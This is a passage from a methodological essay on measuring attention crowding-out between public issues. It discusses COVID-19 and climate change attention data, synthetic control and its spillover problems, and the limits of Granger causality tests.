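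That comparison removes the influence of a few exceptional months but not of an exceptional year, so a longer series would help. *Finite pool of worry and emotions in climate change tweets during COVID-19* (2025), the follow-up to Smirnov and Hsieh's study, covers nearly 24 million tweets from 2018 to 2022. Subtracting the nearly 19 million from 2019 to 2021 leaves about 5 million for 2018 and 2022 together. If the two datasets were comparable, people would have tweeted less about climate change in 2018 than in either 2020 or 2021, and 2019 would be the unusual year. This is only a hint, because the follow-up used a new dataset and 5 million is suspiciously small for two whole years.

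### Whether attention to the virus caused the fall

The timing makes it likely that the pandemic reduced attention to climate change, but it's much less clear that this happened because people were paying attention to the pandemic instead.

The pandemic also removed many of the occasions for talking about climate change. Campaigners moved school strikes and the fiftieth anniversary of Earth Day online in the spring of 2020, and governments postponed that November's United Nations climate summit by a year. The postponement can't explain a drop in March, but it may have kept the total for 2020 low. Spisak and colleagues accept that outlets may also have published fewer climate stories, which would have left Facebook users with fewer to share. They leave the interaction between publishers and readers to future research.

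There were fewer tweets about climate change in 2021 than in 2020, even though the summit took place in Glasgow that November and traditional media covered climate change more. So a shortage of events and articles can't be the whole explanation. But this result also doesn't fit well with crowding out. Attention to the virus had peaked in the spring of 2020, and if it had been displacing climate change, we would expect climate tweets to recover as that attention faded.

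Links about climate change became more common on Facebook again for a while in the autumn of 2020, during record wildfires. The increase was largest in the West, where many of the fires were. This happened even though the United States was reporting more new infections a day than in the spring. People could evidently follow both subjects when both were in the news, which suggests that a lack of climate news was partly responsible for the spring decline.

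The regional figures are harder to interpret. Between the two periods, the share of climate links fell by 77% in the Northeast, 81% in the West and the South, and 83% in the North Central region. The first wave of infections was far worse in the Northeast, so local danger does not seem to have determined how much attention climate change lost. National news about the virus would produce a similar fall everywhere, but so would a national shortage of climate articles.

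Smirnov and Hsieh analyzed daily data to get closer to the cause. Dunaief's *COVID woes reduced the level of climate change concerns, SBU study says* reports that each additional 1,000 American cases was associated with about 40.5 fewer climate tweets that day, and each additional 1,000 deaths with 3,308 fewer. The regressions controlled for media coverage, natural disasters and political variables. Smirnov's explanation to Dunaief was that "people may only really respond to one threat at a time".

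These estimates account for only part of the fall. The United States reported roughly 55,000 cases and 950 deaths a day in 2020. At that rate, the estimate for cases implies about 2,200 fewer tweets a day, and the estimate for deaths about 3,100. The actual number fell by about 6,600 a day between 2019 and 2020, so between half and two thirds of the decline came from something that did not rise and fall with the severity of the pandemic. Possible causes are the end of the 2019 peak, the lasting effect of cancelled events, or attention to the virus itself, which cases and deaths measure poorly. Gozzi and colleagues found that interest in the pandemic dropped sharply after an early peak, and the largest waves of infection came later.

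In terms of the equation above, Smirnov and Hsieh estimated $\Delta B$ for a more severe pandemic, not $b$. People could tweet less about climate on a day with many deaths because they are reading about the virus, but also because they are ill, grieving or looking after children whose school has closed.

Sisco and colleagues' results are closer to the distraction claim because their study measured attention to the virus directly. Their finding on terrorism is especially useful because terrorism had no equivalent of the 2019 climate strikes, so the decline in attention to it is unlikely to be a return to normal after a peak. Still, empty streets and closed borders may have left less terrorism to report. The rise in attention to unemployment shows how badly the extra assumption can fail. Lockdowns had put millions of people out of work, so people didn't need to read about the virus to become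 interested in unemployment.

The *Columbia Journalism Review* (CJR) observed that by the summer of 2020, protests for Black lives and the Trump administration's response were also filling American news, so the pandemic was not the only event competing for attention. Spisak and colleagues' second period runs to 8 August and includes more than two months of those protests. A narrower window would exclude them but would also miss any slow recovery in attention.

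### What happened to concern

Concern about climate change hardly changed while attention to it fell by half or more. The strongest evidence comes from surveys that questioned the same people twice, because a change in their answers can't come from a change in who answered.

Evensen and colleagues' survey began as part of a project on fracking, according to Anthropocene Magazine's *What happens to climate concern in a global pandemic* (2021). The researchers questioned 2,777 people in Britain between 8 and 12 April 2019, and 67% of them answered again in the second half of June 2020, after three months of lockdown. The average answer didn't change significantly on three of four questions about the seriousness of climate change. On the fourth, about the danger to "you and your family", it fell by 0.10 on a five-point scale. People also became very slightly more convinced that climate change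 was real. When asked which was the bigger threat to the future of the world, 55% chose climate change and 33% chose COVID-19. The two were almost level when the question was about the future of the United Kingdom.

A survey with only two rounds can miss what happened in between. Extinction Rebellion began its largest protests in London on 15 April 2019, three days after the first round ended. Concern could have risen throughout 2019 and fallen back to its starting level during the pandemic. Evensen and colleagues doubt this. People who had heard about the protests, the strikes or the wildfires changed their views no differently from people who had not, which makes a large temporary rise less likely. But if nearly everyone had heard about these events, the comparison group would have been small.

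Sisco and colleagues largely fill this gap with surveys. They questioned the same people repeatedly between December 2019 and August 2020 and gathered about 15,000 responses, so the first answers date from after the climate strikes and before the pandemic. Worry about climate change did not fall, and people who became more worried about the virus tended to become more worried about climate change too. Respondents' sense that the two threats were similar explained only part of this link. The link may not be spillover, since a person having a bad month may report more worry about everything. But a large drop in concern about climate change would have shown up in these data.

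The opposing evidence comes from the wording of tweets. Smirnov and Hsieh found less fear and anger in climate tweets on days with more COVID-19 cases and deaths. The follow-up used three standard word lists and found the same pattern for fear, anxiety and other negative emotions. The association was strongest in 2020 and weakened over the next two years. *Finite pool of worry and emotions in climate change tweets during COVID-19* treats this as a challenge to the surveys, but the tweets and the surveys cover different people. The tweets come only from those who were still posting about climate change that day. If the most alarmed users had stopped posting because there were no marches to post about, the average tweet would have become calmer even if no one had changed their mind. The surveys therefore deserve more weight as evidence of how worried the public was.

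This stability contrasts with the period after the financial crisis, when, according to Weber, fewer Americans called climate change a very serious problem. Evensen and colleagues suggest that climate change has since become a "permanent member" of many people's pool of worry. If so, the pandemic results might not apply to newer issues, because concern about them may still fall during a crisis, as concern about climate change did in 2009.

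### Rating a problem and ranking it

Concern about climate change did seem to fall along with attention in one kind of survey. CU Boulder's article cites Gallup polls in which 5% of Americans named climate change as the country's most important problem in December 2019, compared with 2% in mid-2020. Searches for "climate change" and other environmental topics also dropped over the same period.

The two questions measure different things. Evensen and colleagues asked people to rate how serious climate change was, and people could rate the virus just as highly. In Gallup's question, problems compete for answers. If 40% of Americans switched to naming the virus, in equal proportion from every other answer, climate change would fall from 5% to 3% even if everyone was as worried about it as before. This could account for most of the observed drop. Zhu's evidence for a zero-sum agenda came from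 the same kind of question, so the wording may have produced some of the competition he found.

Search data should match "most important problem" polls better than they match ratings of seriousness, because searches for an issue and the share of people who name it in these polls both fall when something more urgent comes along. But a match wouldn't show that searches measure worry, since the polls measure which issue people put first rather than how much they worry about each one. Priority still matters to anyone who wants a government to act.

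Attention can also change how concerned people are about an issue, at least briefly. CU Boulder describes experiments in which Jennifer Cole, Kellen Mrkva and Leaf Van Boven showed pictures of 12 environmental hazards to 100 students and 100 other adults. They directed people's attention to some of the pictures, for example by asking them to press a key whenever a wildfire appeared. After only a few seconds of attention to each of those hazards, people rated them as more severe and more frightening than the others.

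This seems to conflict with the surveys, since months of inattention to climate change during the pandemic barely affected its ratings. One possible reason is that a survey question itself directs attention to the issue. Someone who has not thought about climate change since February has to think about it to say how serious it is. The survey therefore measures how worried people are when reminded, which may be what matters in a referendum, but not how often they worry unprompted, which may matter more for whether they join a campaign or write to a politician.

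A study of crowding out needs separate measures of attention and concern. Anyone who had used Facebook links as a proxy for concern would have reported that it fell by 80% in the spring of 2020, when surveys found almost no decline. Conversely, a survey showing steady concern about issue B can't refute the claim that issue A takes attention from B, because people can stay worried about an issue while reading less about it.

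## Building a comparison with synthetic control

A trend line fitted to issue B's own past can't show how unrelated news affected B after the event. Other issues can help because the same news could have affected them. But no single issue is likely to have moved just like B, and a researcher who picks one by hand can choose whichever gives the desired answer. Synthetic control uses a fixed rule to combine several issues into one comparison.

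*Synthetic Control Methods for Comparative Case Studies* (Abadie, Diamond and Hainmueller, 2010) used synthetic control to study a Californian programme that raised the cigarette tax by 25 cents a pack from January 1989 and paid for anti-smoking campaigns. The rest of the country as a whole was a poor comparison, because in 1988 shops sold 90 packs per person in California and an average of 114 in the 38 states the researchers considered suitable for comparison. But a weighted average of sales in Utah (33%), Nevada (23%), Montana (20%), Colorado (16%) and Connecticut (7%) had followed California's sales closely since 1970. By 2000, annual sales in California were about 26 packs per person lower than in this "synthetic California".

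### How to choose the weights

Suppose there are $J$ comparison series, known as donors, and $Y_{jt}$ is attention to donor $j$ in week $t$. If the event happens in week $T$, the researcher looks for the weights $w_1, \dots, w_J$ that minimise

$$\sum_{t<T}\Big(B_t - \sum_{j=1}^{J} w_j Y_{jt}\Big)^2, \qquad w_j \ge 0, \qquad \sum_{j=1}^{J} w_j = 1.$$

From week $T$ onwards, the estimated effect is the gap between B and the weighted average:

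$$\hat{\tau}_t = B_t - \sum_{j=1}^{J} w_j Y_{jt}.$$

Abadie and colleagues also matched other predictors of smoking, such as cigarette prices and beer consumption. The weights depend only on data from before the event, so a researcher can publish them before looking at what happened next.

The weights are all zero or more and add up to one, so the comparison always stays within the range of the donors. That limit makes sense only if all the series are on a similar scale. The scale of a Google Trends chart is arbitrary, so it is best to divide each series by its own pre-event average.

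The argument for the method starts from a model of attention without the event. In a simple version,

$$Y_{jt} = \delta_t + \lambda_t \mu_j + \varepsilon_{jt},$$

where $\delta_t$ affects all issues equally, $\lambda_t$ is the amount of some kind of news that week, $\mu_j$ is how strongly attention to issue $j$ responds to it, and $\varepsilon_{jt}$ is random variation. For example, suppose heavy election coverage reduces attention to one donor by 10%, doesn't affect another, and reduces attention to B by 5%. An average of the two donors will then fall by 5% as well, in past elections and in the next one. The researcher doesn't need to count any articles, which avoids the problem of imperfect measures of news.

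This works only for kinds of news that varied before the event, so data from 2019 can't show how strongly each issue would respond to a lockdown. The period before the event also has to be long relative to the size of the random variation, or the weights will fit noise.

*Using Synthetic Controls* (Abadie, 2021) adds some conditions. People must not react to the event before week $T$, and if they might have, the researcher should choose an earlier $T$. No donor should have had a large shock of its own, such as a scandal in the same month, that would not have affected B. The event must also not affect the donors, which is the hardest condition to meet in a study of crowding out.

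### Placebo tests and signs of a poor fit

A gap after the event could be due to chance. To see how often gaps that large appear without the event, the researcher repeats the calculation for each donor as if the event had happened there. Some donors are hard to match even before the event, so Abadie and colleagues divided the average squared gap after it by the average squared gap before it. California's ratio was about 130, higher than that of any of the 38 other states. The chance of picking the state with the highest ratio at random from all 39 would have been 1/39, or 0.026.

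The $p$-value is the proportion of series, including B, whose ratio is at least as large as B's. It can't be smaller than $1/(J+1)$, so a study with nine comparison issues can't get a $p$-value below 0.1, however large the effect. Reaching 0.05 requires at least 19 comparison issues.

The clearest sign of a poor fit is a gap before the event. California's average squared gap before 1989 was about 3, and New Hampshire's was 3,437. New Hampshire had the highest sales of all the donors in each of those years, so no average of other states could reproduce them. The same will happen if B is more volatile than every donor. Abadie advises against using the method when the fit is bad.

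A very good fit can also mislead. With many donors and few weeks, some combination will match B's random fluctuations and then fail to predict anything. Rare search terms make this more likely because so much of their movement is sampling noise. The researcher can test for this by pretending that the event happened earlier, fitting the weights to the data before the false date, and seeing whether a gap appears between the false date and the real one. *Community notes reduce engagement with and diffusion of false information online* (2025) includes such a test. Its comparisons start about an hour before most posts received their correction, so a gap during that hour would have been a warning. The researcher can also remove one donor at a time. If the estimate depends on a single issue, something unusual may have happened to that issue.

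### CausalImpact and synthetic difference-in-differences

CausalImpact is a free software package from Google that many analysts use for this kind of question. *Inferring causal impact using Bayesian structural time-series models* (Brodersen, Gallusser and colleagues, 2015) describes the model behind it. The model predicts B from a slowly drifting level, a seasonal pattern if needed, and a regression on the comparison series. The regression coefficients don't have to be positive or add up to one. The model starts by assuming that most of them are zero, then averages over many possible sets of comparison series. It produces a range for the counterfactual, which widens with time after the event.

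The researchers tested the model against an experiment in which an advertiser ran a campaign in 95 randomly chosen American media markets out of 190. A conventional analysis found 84,700 extra visits to the advertiser's website. The researchers then set aside the markets without advertising and used Google Trends data on the advertiser's industry as the comparison. They estimated 85,900 extra visits, an increase of 21% with a 95% interval from 12% to 30%. As a placebo test, they applied the model to the markets without advertising and found an increase of 2%, with an interval from −6% to 10%.

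The match is impressive, but it comes from one campaign with a large effect. In simulations by Brodersen and colleagues, the model usually detected a 25% increase but missed a 1% increase about 90% of the time, so it could easily miss crowding out of a few per cent.

The other relative of synthetic control starts from difference-in-differences, which subtracts the change in a comparison group from the change in B. This assumes that the two would have moved in parallel without the event. *Synthetic Difference in Differences* (Arkhangelsky, Athey and colleagues, 2018) weights the donors to make this assumption more plausible. The weighted donors have to move in parallel with B before the event but not at the same level, which helps if B gets more attention than any of them. The method also gives more weight to the weeks before the event that best predict the donors' values after it.

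Applied to the Californian programme, the three methods gave quite different answers:

| Method | Change in annual packs per person, 1989–2000 | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Difference-in-differences | −27.4 | 16.4 |
| Synthetic control | −19.8 | 7.7 |
| Synthetic difference-in-differences | −13.4 | 7.6 |

Arkhangelsky and colleagues consider the last estimate the most credible, but an ordinary 95% interval around it includes zero. Since the choice of method matters this much for cigarette sales, a study of something as volatile as attention should report results from more than one method.

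### Tweets about protest in Uganda

In *Taxing dissent*, Boxell and Steinert-Threlkeld (2019) applied synthetic control to social media data. On 1 July 2018, Uganda began charging people 200 shillings a day, about five American cents, to use social media. The researchers collected tweets with a known location from across sub-Saharan Africa, counted them in ten-day periods, and built a synthetic Uganda from other countries, mainly Rwanda, Kenya and Ghana.

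The number of people tweeting in Uganda fell by 13% relative to the synthetic version, but tweets with words such as "protest" and "rally" rose by 31%. Tweets with other political words, such as "president", did not clearly increase. The researchers repeated the calculation for each of the other countries as a placebo test. The fall in users was consistently outside the middle 95% of these placebo effects, and the rise in protest tweets was also large compared with them. In a second test, the researchers fitted the weights to data from more than 100 days before the tax and looked for an effect in the last 100 days before it. They found no significant increase in protest tweets or protests.

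The comparison is convincing partly because a Ugandan tax gave people in Ghana little reason to change what they tweeted about. However, it shows the effect of the tax, not of attention to the tax. The tax changed who was still on Twitter and gave people something to protest about. In the first ten days, more than 30% of the protest tweets contained the string "tax", compared with less than 5% normally.

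### When the comparison issues lose attention too

A study of crowding out usually compares issues instead of countries. This is a problem for synthetic control because, if attention is finite, a surge of attention to A may take attention from the donor issues as well as from B.

Suppose attention to B falls from 100 to 92 after the event, attention to the weighted donors falls from 100 to 95, and all of them would have stayed at 100 without it. The true effect on B is −8, but the method reports 92 − 95, or −3. In general, it estimates

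$$\tau_B - \sum_{j=1}^{J} w_j \tau_j,$$

where $\tau_B$ is the effect on B and $\tau_j$ is the effect on donor $j$. Statisticians call this problem interference. It can hide crowding out completely or even make it look like spillover:

| True effect on B | Effect on the donors | Reported effect on B |
|---|---|---|
| −8 | −5 | −3 |
| −8 | −8 | 0 |
| −5 | −8 | +3 |
| −8 | +4 | −12 |

Placebo tests don't reveal the error. If all the donors lose 5 points, each still matches the average of the others, so every placebo gap stays close to zero. Moving the event to an earlier date doesn't help either, because the interference begins with the real event.

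Researchers can sometimes work out the direction of the bias. Abadie discusses a study of how German reunification affected West German incomes, in which Austria had the largest weight. If reunification also hurt Austria, West Germany's true loss was larger than the estimate. By the same reasoning, if the donors could only have lost attention, an estimate of −3 for B would mean that B lost at least 3. But some donors may gain attention instead. Attention to the economy and unemployment rose along with attention to COVID-19, so using those issues as donors would have exaggerated B's loss, as in the last row of the table.

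The same risk arises for attention to people. *Deplatforming Norm-Violating Influencers on Social Media Reduces Overall Online Attention Toward Them* (2024) used difference-in-differences to study 101 influencers whom social networks had banned, some more than once. After a year, Google searches for them were 63% lower than expected (95% interval, 46% to 75%) and views of their Wikipedia pages were 43% lower (24% to 57%). This design overstates the loss if the comparison group includes rivals who gain the banned influencers' audience.

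The size of the problem depends on which subjects A takes attention from. If British tweets with the word "covid" had displaced all other subjects equally, each donor would have lost about 1.5% of its share, which is small compared with the 56% fall in climate change's share. Interference is more serious if A mainly displaces other public issues. This may have happened on Bluesky, where other political subjects lost share when the Iran war broke out, while non-political subjects gained share. Unfortunately, other public issues are also the donors that best reproduce the news cycle.

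If the researcher doesn't know why attention to the donors fell by 5, the example gives a range for A's effect on B. A reduced attention to B by 3 if unrelated news caused the donors' whole fall and affected B equally, and by 8 if A caused the donors' whole fall. To narrow the range, the researcher needs a comparison that A did not affect, or affected by a known amount.

### Places that the news reached unequally

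Researchers can compare attention to B in places or languages where A received different amounts of attention. Suppose attention to A rises by 40 points in one country and 25 in another, and attention to B falls by 8 and 5. Subtracting one fall from the other gives 3, which understates the loss in the first country because the second was affected too. Dividing that 3 by the 15-point difference in attention to A gives a loss of 0.2 points of attention to B for each point gained by A. Multiplying by 40 gives the first country's full loss of 8. This method assumes that each point of attention to A has the same effect in both countries and that nothing else made attention to B change by different amounts in the two countries.

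Communities that use another language can serve as a comparison when a border or a ban limits their exposure to the event being studied. del Rio-Chanona, Laurentsyeva and Wachs (2023), in *Are Large Language Models a Threat to Digital Public Goods?*, compared Stack Overflow, a website where programmers answer one another's questions, with Russian and Chinese equivalents whose users had limited access to ChatGPT. They also compared it with mathematics forums, since ChatGPT was then worse at mathematics than at programming. They estimated that ChatGPT reduced weekly posts on Stack Overflow by 16%.

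Countries that news hasn't reached are harder to find than countries without access to a chatbot. *Sudden Attention Shifts on Wikipedia During the COVID-19 Crisis* (Horta Ribeiro, Gligorić and colleagues, 2020) compares page views for 12 language editions of Wikipedia in the five weeks before and after people began to stay at home, then subtracts the change between the same dates in 2019. Views of the Italian edition rose by about 46% and those of the Swedish edition by 8%, while the Danish edition showed no significant change. The mix of subjects people read about also shifted sharply in 2020 but stayed stable around the same dates in 2019, which serves as a placebo test.

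The difference between Italy and Sweden mostly reflects how long people stayed at home, so it is less useful for studying crowding out than it first appears. Readers of nearly all the Wikipedia editions had already turned to articles about the virus before people began staying at home. Italians had both more free time and more local news about the virus, and either could explain a difference in what they read about climate change. Wikipedia's figures also show an article's language but not the reader's country.

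When a story receives almost equal attention everywhere, a small error in comparing countries can cause a large error in the estimated effect. If attention to A rises by 40 points in one country and 38 in the other, the falls in B should differ by only 0.4 points. Overestimating that difference by one point would raise the estimated loss from 8 points to 28.

### Topics outside the competition

Donors could also be topics that people look up out of need, such as tax forms or bus times. A surge of interest in AI extinction would hardly affect these. But they don't follow the news cycle either, so they can't show how an election affected attention to B. Finding a negative control issue involves the same difficulty. After a very large event, there may be few unaffected topics left. In the Wikipedia data, for example, the share of views going to video games rose and the share going to sport fell,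 and both changes lasted.

In *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks*, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) compared topics within the same websites. In April 2025, the US House of Representatives passed a bill against sexual images published without consent, including fakes made with AI. A week later, one of the largest known websites for such fakes closed. The researchers followed three other sites for 48 weeks and used other kinds of pornography on each site as donors. Posts sharing or requesting fakes rose above the synthetic control on all three sites, which suggests that users had moved there from the closed one.

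The donors may have been affected too, since people who arrived from the closed site could also have posted in other sections. If so, the true increase was larger than the estimate. On one site, the rise began before the House vote. Users may have anticipated the law, or the other sections may have been a poor comparison. The number of sections also limits how low the placebo test's $p$-value can be. 4chan, one of the sites, has 13 adult boards, so even if the researchers used all the others as donors, the $p$-value there could not be lower than 1/13, or 0.077.

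### Modelling the interference

Researchers can also keep affected donors and estimate how much they lost. Di Stefano and Mellace (2024), in *The inclusive synthetic control method*, do this by building a synthetic control for each affected series and solving the resulting equations together. For example, suppose A affects B and a donor C but not a donor D. B's comparison is 60% C and 40% D, and C's comparison is half B and half D. The two gaps are then

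$$g_B = \tau_B - 0.6\,\tau_C, \qquad g_C = \tau_C - 0.5\,\tau_B.$$

If the observed gaps are −5 and −1, the solution is $\tau_B = -8$ and $\tau_C = -5$.

The calculation depends on D being unaffected. If all three issues lost another 5 points, every gap would stay the same, because each comparison would fall as far as the issue itself. The equations can therefore show which issues lost more than others, but not how much they all lost together, which is a problem for studying worldwide news that competes with every issue.

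Other methods need a similar assumption. Cao and Dowd (2019), in *Estimation and Inference for Synthetic Control Methods with Spillover Effects*, ask the researcher to specify how the event's effects spread among the donors, and provide a test of whether that pattern is correct. When they applied their method to California's tobacco programme, they found evidence that the programme had affected other states. A researcher can use a map to judge which states might have been affected. Public issues have no equivalent map, but the overlap between the people who post about each issue might be a reasonable substitute.

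*Synthetic Controls with spillover effects* (2024) proposes replacing each affected donor with a synthetic version of itself, which again requires other, unaffected donors. *Spillover Detection for Donor Selection in Synthetic Control Models* (2024) aims to find those donors from the data. It uses the period before the event to predict each donor's later values, and excludes donors that seem to have been affected. With attention data, an election in the same month could also make a donor's values differ from the prediction. The procedure might then exclude the issues that responded to the election, but the researcher needs those issues to separate the election's effect on B from the effect of A.

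## Testing whether past attention to one issue predicts another

A Granger test checks whether past attention to issue A improves forecasts of attention to issue B, using all the rises and falls in a long series. Unlike synthetic control, it does not need an event to study or comparison issues that the event did not affect.

The economist Clive Granger published the idea in 1969. Hendry and Teräsvirta (2013) trace it in *Clive Granger* to his reading of a paper by the mathematician Norbert Wiener. Earlier definitions of causality in economics dealt with variables that affect one another simultaneously, but Granger's relied on time order, since a cause has to come before its effect.

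### How the test works

The researcher predicts attention to B from its own past, then adds the past of A and checks whether the predictions improve. The larger regression is

$$B_t = \alpha + \sum_{k=1}^{p} \beta_k B_{t-k} + \sum_{k=1}^{p} \gamma_k A_{t-k} + \varepsilon_t,$$

where $p$ is the number of past days, or lags. If A's past adds nothing, every $\gamma_k$ is zero. Let $S_0$ be the sum of squared errors without A, $S_1$ the sum with it, and $T$ the number of days. The test statistic is

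$$F = \frac{(S_0 - S_1)/p}{S_1/(T - 2p - 1)}.$$

If $F$ is larger than chance would usually produce, researchers say that A "Granger-causes" B. They can't use $F$ to distinguish crowding out from spillover, because it is large in both cases, so they add up the coefficients $\gamma_k$. If the sum is negative, high attention to A tends to be followed by low attention to B.

A vector autoregression (VAR) contains one such equation for each of several issues:

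$$y_t = c + \sum_{k=1}^{p} \Phi_k\, y_{t-k} + e_t.$$

Here $y_t$ lists the attention to all $n$ issues on day $t$, and each $\Phi_k$ is an $n \times n$ table of coefficients. The entry in B's row and A's column is $\gamma_k$. Including more issues matters because adding a variable can reverse a conclusion about which series Granger-cause which, as Hendry and Teräsvirta warn. But the number of coefficients grows with $n^2$.

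### Trends, lags and repeated tests

Many attention series drift up or down for years, which can make unrelated series look connected. The extreme case is a random walk, a series that changes by a random amount at each step and has no average to return to. In 1926, the statistician Udny Yule showed that ordinary tests at the 5% level give a significant result for two unrelated random walks more than 70% of the time.

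The usual remedy is differencing, which replaces each week's level with the change since the week before. This discards long-run relationships between the levels. If existential risk slowly drew attention away from present harms over five years, each weekly change would be tiny compared with the noise, and the test would probably fail to detect the effect.

The Toda–Yamamoto procedure (1995) uses the original series rather than their differences. If the series would need differencing at most $d$ times, the researcher fits a VAR with $p + d$ lags but tests only A's first $p$ coefficients. With seven lags and one difference, for example, the model has eight lags and the test covers the first seven. The extra lag makes the usual significance test valid in large samples but reduces its power. Neither approach removes a confounder that has a trend, such as the spread of chatbots.

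The number of lags should cover the longest delay at which A could plausibly help predict B. The manual for the statistics program EViews, *Granger Causality*, advises using more lags rather than fewer. With too few, the regression leaves out part of B's own past, and A's past can seem to help predict B only because it is correlated with the part left out. Seven lags are a sensible minimum for daily data because attention follows a weekly rhythm.

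Daily data are usually better than weekly data for this test. Suppose attention to A affects attention to C the next day, and C affects B the day after. A researcher with data from only every second day would find a direct link from A to B and none through C. Weekly averages can also put cause and effect in the same week, but the test needs them in different weeks.

Noise in the data can also make the test find a link that doesn't exist. The regression controls only for B's past as the researcher measured it. If Google's sampling makes that measure noisy, and A and B usually rise together, then A's past will contain information about B's true past that the measure misses. A's past can then help predict B even if A has no effect on B. Elvira (2026), in *From Granger causality to causal structure in dynamical systems*, lists noise-free measurement among the assumptions of the standard test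 and says that researchers often violate these assumptions.

Researchers also need to correct for the number of tests. Ten issues make 90 ordered pairs, so a 5% threshold would produce four or five links by chance. The Bonferroni correction, the simplest, divides the threshold by the number of tests, which here gives about 0.0006. The Benjamini–Hochberg method is less strict and limits the expected proportion of false links among those reported.

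Testing several lags and choosing the best one makes a false positive more likely. Kwak and colleagues did this with 14 lags when they compared news and searches about foreign countries. If there were no real relationship, 14 independent tests at the 5% significance level would give at least one false positive 51% of the time. Tests at neighbouring lags overlap, so the true rate is lower, but still above 5%.

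### When news reaches one issue first

Even a test that avoids all these problems can find an effect that doesn't exist. Suppose the amount of news $N_t$ varies unpredictably from day to day. People respond to it at once by posting about A, but posts about B respond a day later, perhaps because they come from experts who take longer to write:

$$A_t = N_t, \qquad B_t = 0.8\,N_{t-1} + v_t.$$

Let $N$ have variance 1 and the noise $v$ have variance 0.36, so that B also has variance 1. B's own past does not help predict B. Adding yesterday's A reduces the variance of the prediction error from 1 to 0.36. With 100 days of data and one lag, $F$ would be about 172, and any value above 4 is significant at the 5% level.

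Yet attention to A has no effect on attention to B. If everyone stopped posting about A tomorrow, there would be just as many posts about B the day after, because those posts depend only on the news. If the 0.8 were −0.8, because heavy news about A made editors drop stories about B from the next day's paper, the same test would appear to show attention to A crowding out attention to B.

The false result looks more convincing because the test also finds no link in the other direction, since yesterday's B can't predict today's news. *Testing Granger Non-Causality in Panels with Cross-Sectional Dependencies* (2022) recommends discarding pairs of series that each predict the other, because a hidden common cause can produce a one-way link only if it affects one series later than the other. Audiences often learn about the same news at different speeds, although such differences may be unusual in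 some other fields.

Adding yesterday's news to the regression would help if A were not identical to the news. Suppose A also has random variation with a variance of 1. The coefficient on yesterday's A is then 0.40 without a control for news, 0.27 with a measure of news that is half noise, and zero with a perfect measure.

Omitting an intermediate step from a regression is less serious than omitting a common cause. If attention to A makes editors cut their coverage of B, and this reduces attention to B a day later, a regression without data on coverage will still link A to B. As Elvira points out, this effect is real, although it wrongly appears to be direct.

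### When the effect is over within a day

The opposite error is just as easy to produce. Suppose attention to A reduces attention to B on the same day, and today's attention to A has no connection with yesterday's:

$$A_t = u_t, \qquad B_t = -0.5\,A_t + v_t.$$

Each extra unit of attention to A takes half a unit from B. But past attention to A doesn't help predict today's attention to A, so it doesn't help predict today's attention to B either. Every $\gamma_k$ is therefore zero, and a longer series would only confirm this more precisely. This could easily happen in practice, because someone who spends an evening reading about A skips an article about B that same evening.

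The effect still appears in the data as a same-day correlation between A and B, which a VAR leaves in its error terms. The correlation is −0.45 if $u$ and $v$ both have a variance of 1. Some researchers use a stronger version of the test that includes today's A, which would detect this link. However, the same correlation could arise because B reduces A or because a news story affects both. Separating these possibilities requires further assumptions, which a structural VAR supplies.

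If attention to A persists, the ordinary test can detect a same-day effect indirectly. Suppose 60% of each day's attention to A carries over to the next. Yesterday's A then predicts today's A and has a coefficient of −0.3 in the equation for B. The test detects the effect but gets its size and timing wrong. Posts are timestamped, so a researcher who collects them can repeat the test hour by hour to check for a link at shorter delays.

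### What lead-lag studies have found

The study of Ebola news by Towers and colleagues shows how much the delay matters. They tested whether the number of news videos on one day predicted searches and tweets on the next, and the reverse, using six weeks of daily data. They also estimated the average delay between seeing a video and reacting to it:

| Searches or tweets | Estimated delay | $p$-value, news predicts them | $p$-value, they predict news |
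|---|---|---|---|
| Tweets with "Ebola" | Under a day | 0.11 | 0.89 |
| Tweets with "Ebola" and "symptoms" | Under a day | 0.02 | 0.93 |
| Searches for "Ebola" | 0.7 days | 0.02 | 0.37 |
| Searches for "Ebola symptoms" | 0.7 days | 0.02 | 0.31 |
| Searches for "Do I have Ebola" | 3.8 days | 0.09 | 0.65 |

The test found no significant link from news to tweets containing "Ebola", although a model in which news prompts tweets immediately accounted for 75% of the variation in tweets. Towers and colleagues caution that the test can miss an effect that happens faster than the interval between observations. For "Do I have Ebola", most of the reaction probably came later than the single day the test allowed. None of the ten results has a $p$-value below 0.005, the threshold under a Bonferroni correction. That correction is strict for such similar series, though, and in every row the evidence that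 news came first is stronger than the evidence for the reverse.

Most studies of this kind test whether one group's attention to an issue predicts another group's later attention to the same issue. In *Who Leads?*, Barberá, Casas and colleagues (2019) studied tweets from 2013 and 2014 by members of the US Congress, their supporters, other citizens and 36 news outlets. They used software to identify 46 political issues, such as gun violence and the minimum wage, and measured the share of each group's daily attention given to each issue. They then used a vector autoregression (VAR) to predict each group's attention to an issue from every group's attention to it over the previous seven days.

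The results are impulse responses, the model's predictions of what follows when one group's attention rises. If Republican supporters increased an issue's share of their attention by 10 percentage points for a day, members of Congress from both parties would give it about 3 points more in total over the next 15 days. The same increase by Democrats in Congress would add only 0.75 points to the supporters' attention, and an increase by Republicans in Congress would add 1.25 points. A 10-point rise among the general public would add 2 points to the attention of Democrats in Congress and 1.5 points to that of Republicans in Congress.

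Barberá and colleagues conclude that politicians follow the public more than they lead it, but say they can't rule out confounding. The result could partly reflect how quickly each group responds to events. If supporters tweet about an event within minutes while a politician's staff take a day to approve a statement, supporters will appear to lead even if both are responding to the event. The model includes news outlets' tweets, which should reduce this problem but can't remove it if those tweets measure the news imperfectly.

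*The Dynamics of Public Attention* (Neuman, Guggenheim and colleagues, 2014) compared attention to 29 political issues in traditional and social media in 2012. Attention in the two was correlated, but each also had its own pattern over time. The two interacted in complex ways, and neither simply followed the other.

None of these results shows whether one issue takes attention from another. To test that with Barberá and colleagues' data, a researcher would have to put different issues in the same VAR. With all 46 issues and seven lags, each equation would have 322 coefficients on past attention, plus a constant, and only about 730 days of data to estimate them from. Because the data are shares, some negative links could also appear simply because a rise in one share has to be offset by falls in others. A more practical test would use counts and include two issues, a few competing issues and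 a measure of news.

### Whether newer methods escape the common cause

Transfer entropy measures how much A's past reduces uncertainty about today's B once B's past is known. Unlike the standard Granger test, it can detect nonlinear relationships, such as attention to A reducing attention to B only above some threshold. But it doesn't solve the problem of a common cause. When the data follow a joint normal distribution, transfer entropy is half the natural logarithm of a ratio: the error variance when predicting B without A's past, divided by the error variance with it. In the example in which news reaches B a day late, transfer entropy is half of $\ln(1/0.36)$, or 0.51, even though A has no effect on B.

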